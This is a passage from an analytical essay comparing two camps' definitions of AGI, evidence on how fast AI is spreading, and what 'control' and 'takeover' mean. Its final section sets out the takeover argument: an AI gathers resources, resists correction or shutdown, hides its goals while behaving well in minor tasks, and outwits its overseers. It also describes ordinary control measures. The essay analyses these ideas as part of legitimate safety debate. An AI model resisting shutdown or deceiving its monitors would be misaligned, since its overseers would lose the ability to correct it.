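Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can simulate real workplaces well enough to find out in advance whether a system could do the work. If they are right, a company might build strong AGI without being sure that it had. But many ordinary properties are hard to measure. AGI also wouldn't become a joint property just because building it required long feedback from the real world. A pianist may need years of concerts to become great, but the skill is then hers. The claim about feedback is a forecast about how people could build AGI, which the other camp can understand and still think wrong.

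More ordinary examples support the joint view better. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are mediocre at chess, but one that can download and run a chess engine is superhuman, so whether a model is "good at chess" depends on whether it has internet access. The joint statement's definition includes "cheaper", which depends on wages and the price of chips. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, meaning AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Whether an AI meets that definition depends partly on the company. The fast-takeover camp's concepts therefore also depend on an AI's surroundings, but mostly on things an AI company controls or can look up, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's concept depends on laws, norms and institutions everywhere.

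### A threshold that moves

Another problem with OpenAI's formula is that "humans are a moving target". When AI automates a task, the task becomes cheaper and its market value falls. People move to work that AI can't yet do, and that work becomes a growing share of what counts as economically valuable.

In an imaginary economy, ten kinds of work are each worth $10 billion a year. An AI system outperforms people at six of them, or 60% of the total value, which is "most". Competition then cuts the price of those six by 90%. If customers buy the same amount as before, the six are now worth $6 billion and the other four are still worth $40 billion. The system now outperforms people at 13% of economically valuable work ($6 billion of the $46 billion total), although its abilities haven't changed. The size of the drop depends on demand. If customers bought ten times as much of the cheaper work,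 the share would stay at 60%.

Machines now do vastly more physical work than people do, as the joint statement notes. By the standards of 1750, when spinning and threshing were a large part of the economy, machines passed the "most valuable work" mark long ago, but people still have jobs.

One remedy is to use the list of jobs from a fixed year. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, mentions a threshold used in forecasting: AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted it. This threshold doesn't change as jobs change, but a system could meet it while most people worked in jobs that didn't exist in 2025.

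Strong AGI avoids the problem in another way. Because it learns and adapts at least as well as top humans, it would also switch to new tasks at least as well as they do when old ones are automated. Both camps accept this in the joint statement. The moving target is therefore a serious objection to OpenAI's formula but hardly affects the definition that the fast-takeover camp uses.

### Levels, test batteries and an exam

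Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term AGI in the early 2000s, according to Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* (2025). Goertzel wanted it to cover systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown when the systems were built. Sun finds that definitions have since shifted towards what companies can measure and achieve.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, grades systems by breadth, the range of mental tasks they can handle, and depth, how well they perform them. Depth runs from Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person) through Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues think most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to a system that is Competent across a wide range of tasks. They grade autonomy separately,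 so a tool that only answers questions could qualify as AGI. They placed the language models of the time at Emerging. They describe what a good set of tests would look like but, as Aguilera Briones points out, don't supply one.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a psychometric definition of AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities, and adapted human tests for machines. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The models did well where knowledge helps and very badly at storing long-term memories. Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and its human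 researchers checked it.

A total score can mislead. If the ten domains count equally, a system that is perfect in nine but can't form new memories gets 90%, yet it isn't AGI under this definition, which requires a match across the whole profile. It's also unclear whether the tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure what people say they measure. Psychologists have a century of evidence about memory tests in humans, but Aguilera Briones notes that this evidence doesn't establish that the same tests measure the same ability in a machine.

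The forecasting site Metaculus uses an exam to decide the question *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, posted by a user called Anthony (2016). About 2,800 people have made forecasts, which at one point gave a 96% chance. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, which has an earlier deadline, quotes the rules. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students from top universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Everyone can use the internet, and the interviewers design the questions to favour the humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such criteria reward systems for beating tests rather than for being useful.

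Some researchers think AI has already passed a reasonable standard for AGI. Chen and colleagues made this case in *Nature*, using increasingly demanding tiers of performance. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) reply that the tiers don't all measure one property, so passing them can't establish general intelligence.

Even small changes in wording affect forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would take these milestones to be nearly the same, yet the median dates are 69 years apart.

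### One model, seven answers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his fuller remarks, which were more careful. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun, and suggested people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. The next day, the education writer Stefan Bauschard settled on "proto-AGI" in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026).

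Astra seems to have no published results on DeepMind's levels, the psychometric tests or the Metaculus exam, so several of the answers below are inferences from older models.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Bauschard saw big advances in agency and computer use, but no proof of superiority at most valuable work |
| DeepMind's levels | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | Much weaker models were already Emerging; nobody has fixed the tests for Competent |
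| Psychometric | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57% a year earlier |
| Metaculus exam | Would probably pass | Frontier models are especially strong in the three subjects |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | They thought that earlier models were good enough |
| Strong AGI as a system | No | *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* still put a lesser milestone in the future |
| Strong AGI as a joint property | No answer yet | It depends on what people and institutions do with it |

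For the psychometric row, a straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would put a model released in September 2026 at about 70%. Two scores are weak evidence for a trend, and a model with a working long-term memory could score well above 70%.

The strong AGI row is firmer. In the update, which appeared shortly before Astra, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thought an Automated Coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times. In his simple model, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. AGI in his sense would come later. Astra may have shifted these numbers, but only a large shift would change this row.

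Brockman's appeal to hindsight sounds like Narayanan and Kapoor's, but he seems to mean that if future historians date AGI to Astra, they will have discovered something that was already true of the model in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system's transformative impact "is yet to be determined at the moment the system is released", so on their view there is nothing to discover yet at that point.

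This looks like one of Wang's truth-value gaps. "Astra is AGI" would be like "event A happened before event B" with no observer specified. Narayanan and Kapoor can say that an environment is missing, but society might take decades to supply one, whereas a physicist can specify an observer in a few words.

### Who should decide, and do values get in the way?

Rather than add another definition, Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for judging claims that AGI has arrived. It grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

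- Is there a test whose result competent people would agree on?
- Does the definition require breadth, over a range of tasks that nobody can adjust afterwards?
- Is it explicit about whether AGI must act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Does the rule stay comparable over time?

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. The procedure produces no total score and doesn't itself classify any system as AGI.

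The psychometric definition gets three high ratings and two partial ones. OpenAI's charter gets five partial ratings, and a loose standard of beating humans at many tasks gets one partial and four low. Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim could be correct on the loose standard. The psychometric definition also compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that adult in every domain, and the models tested in 2025 fell short. So anyone who makes the claim should first state the definition, the comparison group, the range of tasks and who will certify the result.

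OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why the audit is useful. Sun cites a report that the companies' contract defined AGI as systems able to bring OpenAI $100 billion in profits, a definition that has little to do with intelligence. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI originally decided for itself when AGI had arrived. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they agreed that the remaining payments would no longer depend on technological milestones. When Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that September, his description did not trigger any contractual clause.

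The procedure is a sensible checklist, but it's untested. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and nobody knows whether other people would give the same scores. The procedure also can't be used to choose between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor's concept would do badly on the first criterion, because they deny that anyone can run a decisive test when a system comes out. Aguilera Briones accepts that the criteria suit public verdicts, and that people who want to forecast AI or take early precautions might weigh them differently.

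Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that people can't agree on a definition of AGI because they want different things from AI. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy", so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter favours paid work over other kinds, so raising one's own children doesn't count. DeepMind leaves physical tasks out of its levels without explaining why, although they are no harder to test. Others have proposed a physical test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home.

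In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues warn of an "Illusion of Consensus", in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. They want researchers to treat the disagreement as a sign of conflicting values and to argue about those values openly.

This explains the differences between OpenAI's and DeepMind's definitions quite well. It is less convincing for the two camps, because both care about what AI will do to people's lives and whether people will stay in control. They disagree about how closely those effects depend on what the system can do. If great capability quickly brings wealth and power, it makes sense to define AGI by capability, since the rest will follow. If diffusion takes decades, that definition leaves out most of what matters. Each camp's definition therefore follows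 from a belief about cause and effect, which evidence could change.

### Does "every task at expert level" make sense?

The timelines update defines AGI as AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The evaluation organisation METR has used a similar definition: AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that take months. A common objection is that AI abilities are jagged. A model can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another, so there may be no point at which AI reaches the human level.

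The AI Futures Project doesn't answer this objection in the update, but there is a simple answer. We can divide the system's performance on each task by that of the best human experts, and say the system reaches the threshold when the smallest of these ratios is at least 1. It may match the experts on some tasks years before it matches them on others. Uneven abilities delay the threshold and make it harder to predict, but the threshold is still coherent.

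The word "virtually" does make the threshold imprecise. The last few tasks may be the hardest, so AI could reach a threshold of 95% of tasks years before one of 99.9%. Some tasks also have no agreed scale. Critics disagree, for example, about who the best novelists are. These are problems of vagueness, but a vague term can still clearly apply in some cases, as "bald" does to some people.

The threshold is coherent, but jaggedness is a reason to doubt its importance, because the threshold might come too late to serve as a warning. By the time a system matches experts at the last task where they still lead, it will be far ahead of them at most others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society long before it is humanlike in every respect. The fast-takeover camp partly agrees, which is why it forecasts the Automated Coder separately and why its signatories think AI might stop being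 normal somewhat before strong AGI.

### Where the two uses agree and where they part

The two camps apply the term the same way in the clearest cases. All the signatories of the joint statement think that in 2029 there may still be AI systems that get top marks on every current benchmark but can't reliably book a flight to Paris. Neither camp would call that strong AGI. Both would say strong AGI had arrived if AI systems were running laboratories and law firms better than the best people could, and learning each new job as it appeared.

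The two sides can classify a system differently when its abilities and social role don't match. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers. The post argues that it is hard to see how such systems could fall far short of AGI. That is a fair point if AGI is a property of the system. For Narayanan, the advisers can still be normal technology because people decide how much authority they have.

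In the reverse case, thousands of specialised tools have transformed the economy, but none of them can learn a new trade. The fast-takeover camp would not call this AGI, though Narayanan and Kapoor would see in it the kind of impact that makes people care about AGI.

The most important case is the central scenario of *AI 2027*, in which a company has a system that can do everything top experts can and keeps it inside its own data centres. Kokotajlo and colleagues would call this system AGI and say that the most dangerous period has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to build it that way, and as they use the word, the description covers only half of what would make the system AGI.

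Both camps could describe this case without using the word "AGI". Sarma and colleagues distinguish the dates when a capability first exists, when people put it to work in widely used products, and when society measurably changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could each adopt this distinction without contradicting themselves. They would still disagree about whether the capability can arise in a laboratory, and whether measurable social change would follow it by months or decades.

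## Is AI spreading fast or slowly, and what does "diffusion" measure?

The two camps disagree about how fast AI is spreading today, a question that doesn't require a forecast. The AI Futures Project writes that AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever". Narayanan and Kapoor completely disagree, and they complain that each side grows more certain of its own reading as more evidence comes out. Because both sides can look up the same surveys, this dispute is a good test of how much of their disagreement is about words.

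### Four stages and a slogan

A tool from the health-software company Epic illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The invention was a way for computers to learn patterns from patient records, and the innovation was the tool itself. Adoption was a hospital's decision to use it, and diffusion was its spread from hospital to hospital, along with any changes to working practices and rules.

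In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who doesn't yet suspect it. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They conclude that in high-stakes work, diffusion lags decades behind innovation.

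Alexander and colleagues regard these examples as outdated. In the 2010s, a hospital's managers had to buy an expensive system, install it and send doctors to training sessions, but a doctor can now open ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander and colleagues also think Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine the pace.

In the 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment means making a capability available to users. A company can now do this for hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but those people still have to learn what the tool is good for, change their habits and find out when not to trust it. Their most striking example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared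 in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Later evidence from that example supports the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor report that GPT-5's automatic switching between models dramatically increased the use of thinking models. At least part of the delay came from a menu that most users ignored, and OpenAI removed that obstacle in a single release.

They also object to a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Facebook or Netflix. Social networks are of little use until other people join, and Netflix required a subscription, so slower growth was to be expected. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work. They add that growth slowed once curious people had tried ChatGPT, and that a year later it apparently had only 200 million users.

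The slogan only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion is slow. When researchers ask people whether they used AI last week, they are measuring use, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition anyone who decides to use AI has adopted it. If most adults are adopters, calling diffusion slow requires a further claim. Narayanan and Kapoor do make this more interesting claim, which is that the number of adopters matters less than how long they use AI and what they use it for.

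### One survey, two readings

The most cited figures come from surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), reported in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. The economists ask representative samples of Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They first found that 40% of adults used it in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults after three years, so on this measure AI spread much faster.

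But most people used it infrequently, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The economists estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so they were in effect assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that PCs were expensive, whereas people can try a chatbot at little or no cost. They conclude that AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. That could be right, but the comparison also requires knowing how many hours early PC owners spent at their machines, which they don't report. Correcting for price makes sense when estimating how much people valued each technology, but not when estimating how soon society will feel the effects, because AI really is cheap.

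The economists have continued the survey and now put the August 2024 figure at 45%. The newer numbers come from the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| Generative AI in the United States | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
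| Workers who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The fast-takeover camp can point out that the share of work hours done with AI assistance rose by half in less than two years. The normal-technology camp can reply that almost 94% of work hours are still done without AI, more than three years after ChatGPT came out.

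If users and non-users work equally long hours, the average weekly user had AI's help for about 15% of their working time in 2024 and about 16% in 2026, so most of the growth came from new users. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between breadth and depth, although an influx of light users could be hiding heavier use by people who started earlier.

The time savings are workers' own estimates. They average 2.2% of working time across all workers, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. In the survey for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time. About half of them saved almost nothing, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few took longer than before. Saved time doesn't necessarily lead to more output, since a worker who finishes early may take a longer break.

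Economists at the St. Louis Fed describe adoption as widespread but shallow. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 and asked those who used AI which of their tasks it regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But in fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the people who performed the task used AI for it.

Computer and information research scientists used it most, at 87%. The fast-takeover camp would expect such high use in the occupation closest to AI research. Only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used it, although a standard method of predicting adoption from the content of the job gives 61%. The economists attribute shortfalls like this to sensitive records, privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which are the kind of reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption.

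People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. This suggests that after AI spreads to more people, they will use it for more tasks, but it also means that people need time to learn.

### Two numbers about doctors

The two camps' figures for doctors' use of chatbots look impossible to reconcile, and neither camp's description quite matches the survey behind it. Alexander and colleagues write that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says this feels like the right number. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

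The 76% comes from a poll of a little over 100 doctors by the news site Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. *Some doctors are using public AI chatbots in clinical decisions* (Somogyi, 2024) quotes the original report. According to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part, so the share of all doctors must have been lower than 76%. Of the respondents, 97% said they did something to check the output.

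The 12% comes from the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025). In November 2024 the association gave 1,183 practising physicians a list of 15 uses of AI and asked which they "currently incorporate into your practice". Twelve per cent chose "assistive diagnosis". The label doesn't mention chatbots or second opinions. A doctor who used software to read scans could have chosen it, and one who occasionally typed symptoms into ChatGPT might not have counted that as part of their practice.

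The two results may be compatible. If a quarter of doctors used general-purpose chatbots in 2024, the poll's 76% would be 19% of all doctors. Just over half of the poll's respondents said they used chatbots to support diagnosis, which would be about 13% of all doctors, close to the association's 12%. The figure of a quarter is only illustrative, because neither survey measured the share of doctors who used chatbots. But much of the gap between 76% and 12% could arise because the surveys used different denominators and asked about different uses.

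Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted too readily that a majority of doctors were using AI. The American Medical Association originally reported that 66% of doctors used AI in 2024. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) split that figure into 48% who used at least one of the listed tools and 18% who were uncertain which ones their practice offered. The 2026 figures are 72% and 9%, which the association added together for the headline *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. Use of AI for assistive diagnosis rose to 17%, and use for summarising medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%.

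Once the numbers are clarified, a smaller disagreement remains about doctors' use of chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is sensible to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, because even an unreliable tool can catch errors. They expect malpractice law and professional codes to stop doctors from handing over their decisions. Alexander and colleagues think the important point is that doctors started consulting chatbots mostly without their institutions' involvement. Both views could easily be right, in which case a study of the software that hospitals formally adopt would underestimate AI's influence on treatment, even though doctors remain responsible for treatment decisions.

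### Counting businesses, or the people who work for them

Official figures on firms differ even more than the ones on doctors. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three kinds of figure can describe the same economy. Imagine 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 1,000. Only the large firm adopts AI, and a third of its staff use it. Then 1% of firms have adopted AI, about 50% of people work at a firm that has, and about 17% of people use it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Fewer than 1% of US firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56% of workers.

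Allen thinks such differences are probably the main reason for the gap, but they don't seem to explain all of it. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census Bureau's data by firm size up to October 2026, when about 41% of the largest firms and between 21% and 34% of firms in the other size groups reported using AI. Weighting each group by its share of workers, using Allen's figures, gives about 34%, which is still less than half of 78%, although giant companies within the top group may pull the true number up. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answered and what they counted as use. The 78% comes from a survey of senior executives, who may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

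Measured adoption also depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any" business function instead, which raised the share to about 18%, a larger increase than in the previous two years.

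Under the broader question, the share of firms reporting AI use stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 24.6% by early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Later that month, the Bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order. Willison found that it now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau may therefore soon report that a quarter of American firms use superintelligence, although neither camp believes that they do.

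Firms report few effects so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. For the next three, they predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4% and a fall in employment of 0.7%. In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of answers reported no change in employment due to AI, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

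These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy up to early 2026, but they don't rule out faster change later. The executives' modest forecasts are weak evidence about later change, because most of the executives had little experience using AI.

### Are a few adopters enough?

The AI Futures Project also replies that its case depends mostly on the AI companies, the government and the military. This reply would hold even if every survey showed slow adoption.

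AI companies face little regulation, and their staff are unusually good at using AI and can try new models before anyone else. Politicians and officials who rely on AI could let it influence the rules that govern it, which might speed up adoption further. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI "daily or several times a week". The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, over a year earlier than a similar event in *AI 2027*.

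Some of this evidence is weak by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. A contract shows that the military plans to use AI, but not how much its officers rely on it. A civil servant who uses a chatbot every day may use it only to polish emails.

But the argument does expose a problem with counting hours. In April 2025, news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs, because several popular chatbots suggested a similar method when asked. The government denied it. If it did happen, a single chatbot session affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the share of work hours spent using AI. Alexander and colleagues make the same point about Amazon, which matters a great deal although the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

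They also suggest measuring how much users are willing to pay for AI, which they say is growing at a historic rate. Revenue measures how much buyers value the product, but it can grow quickly while use remains narrow. Allen thinks heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the current investment in AI.

The fast-takeover camp worries most about a laboratory automating all of its research, which national surveys could hardly detect. The Census Bureau draws on a sample of 1.2 million businesses, and such a laboratory would count as one more firm using AI. How quickly dentists, builders, doctors and lawyers adopt AI is therefore weak evidence for or against *AI 2027*. Alexander and colleagues use fast adoption by doctors and lawyers to show that people are less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor think, but their main scenario doesn't depend on those people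 adopting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less from what happens inside a laboratory. Yet they signed the joint statement that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and so conceded that rapid adoption by one company could matter before the technology had spread anywhere else. They think it very unlikely, though, that a company could get that far on its own. This part of the dispute is about whether AI can speed up its own development, so agreeing on a definition of "diffusion" would not resolve it.

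### After the measure is named

Both camps could accept every figure in this section, including those that sound bad for their side. Neither has to call the other's figures meaningless, which we might expect them to do if "diffusion" had no common meaning for them. They can drop the word and talk about the share of adults who use AI or the share of hours in which they use it. Then "the fastest-spreading technology ever" and "slow diffusion" no longer contradict each other, at least as descriptions of the present.

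The two sides still disagree about which measure predicts AI's effects on society, and the best measure probably depends on the effect. For productivity, hours of use and changes in how firms work seem to be better guides than the number of users. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find large differences in adoption between the United States and Europe, which they link partly to how firms manage their staff and whether firms encourage AI use. Workers in both places can use many of the same chatbots, so deployment alone doesn't explain the difference.

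Other effects reach people through their phones, without any firm having to reorganise first. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*, 54.8% of working-age Americans used generative AI outside work in the second quarter of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions, and the delusions that some people develop while talking to flattering chatbots, took most observers by surprise. For effects like these, the number of users and how attached they become may be the better guide.

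The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, complains that the debate between the camps leaves a lot out. Farrell compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a vast scale and change how people deal with one another. On that view, work hours and the number of users are incomplete measures of diffusion because they don't show which relationships are changing.

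For the takeover that *AI 2027* describes, the relevant measure would be how much a few companies and government bodies rely on AI for important decisions and for AI research. Public surveys cover very little of this.

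## What do "control" and "takeover" mean to each side?

The two camps would often disagree about whether an official who makes most decisions on an AI system's advice is still in control of it or has lost control without noticing. They use "control" and "takeover" as a pair, much as students learn "force" and "mass" together on Kuhn's account, so if they differ over one word, they also differ over the other. For the fast-takeover camp, control is authority over a system more capable than its overseers, and a takeover happens when people lose that authority. For the normal-technology camp, control is a set of ordinary practices that keep AI systems from gaining much power, and a takeover by AI is a remote possibility.

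### Control as a set of ordinary practices

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize discussions of control for focusing on two extremes. At one extreme, developers align a model and then let it make the safety decisions while it runs. At the other, a person reviews and approves everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor think this second approach, known as keeping a human in the loop, loses most of the benefit of automation. The reviewer ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or a less careful competitor takes the business.

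They prefer methods that fall in between. Auditors check how well a system does its job before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set threshold. The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, limits each system's access to what its task requires. Designers can also make a system's actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one.

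Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent can pay existing suppliers but can't add new ones. Each payment waits a day before it goes out, all payments stop if the daily total passes £20,000, and an accountant checks a sample every week. Nobody approves each payment or needs to know what goals the agent has. If the agent went wrong, it could only pay the wrong amounts to existing suppliers.

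Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Factory workers once did most tasks by hand, and now many of them monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They think market forces will drive a similar change in office work, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They add that "control", broadly defined, could include specifying exactly what an AI system should do. By that definition, a translator who writes instructions for a machine and corrects its drafts is doing AI control, though few people in the fast-takeover camp would call it that.

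They allow for an exception to the argument from market forces. A company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before its customers can leave. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. But they see this mainly as a problem of one company having too much power.

### Control over something more capable than its overseers

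The fast-takeover camp starts from a different kind of system. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning in five steps:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what people want an AI system to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, a system will probably find some intermediate goals useful, such as gaining resources and continuing to exist.
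3. AI systems that can improve AI may become far more capable than people in a short time.
4. People discover that the system isn't doing what they meant and try to change it or turn it off. It resists, because either would stop it from reaching its goal.
5. A system with much greater abilities than its overseers can anticipate what they will try, and they can't regain control.

If all five steps are right, the methods in the bill-paying example work only until the AI system can outwit the people and software they rely on. An accountant can catch an agent's mistakes, but would be a poor check on an agent that can persuade almost anyone of almost anything.

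The AI Futures Project therefore regards control as an early measure, most useful when AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The AI Futures Project accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Its main argument is an analogy with spying. Someone defending an ordinary email account can assume that the spam filter isn't secretly on the attacker's side, that the attacker won't spend as much as a government would, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal system that protects the account. A country defending itself against a foreign intelligence service can't make such assumptions, so it also checks whether its own employees are loyal. The CIA, for example, has to worry about Russian agents on its staff even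 if its cybersecurity is good. The AI Futures Project thinks that a superintelligent adversary would break all three assumptions, and that alignment, the equivalent of loyalty in this analogy, would become essential.

The analogy is a good reason to want alignment as well as control, but it only partly supports the claim that control will fail. Intelligence agencies are never certain of anyone's loyalty, so they vet their staff and also restrict what each employee can see (the principle of least privilege). This works fairly well because a traitor is about as clever as the people looking for traitors. The analogy doesn't show what would happen if the traitor were much cleverer, which is the case the two sides dispute.

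Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will be much more capable than its overseers. They compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people who don't, and expect no large gap in most areas that matter. They say the control problem is more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They also think an AI system that takes instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. The fast-takeover camp replies that a system with hidden goals would behave well in minor jobs and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

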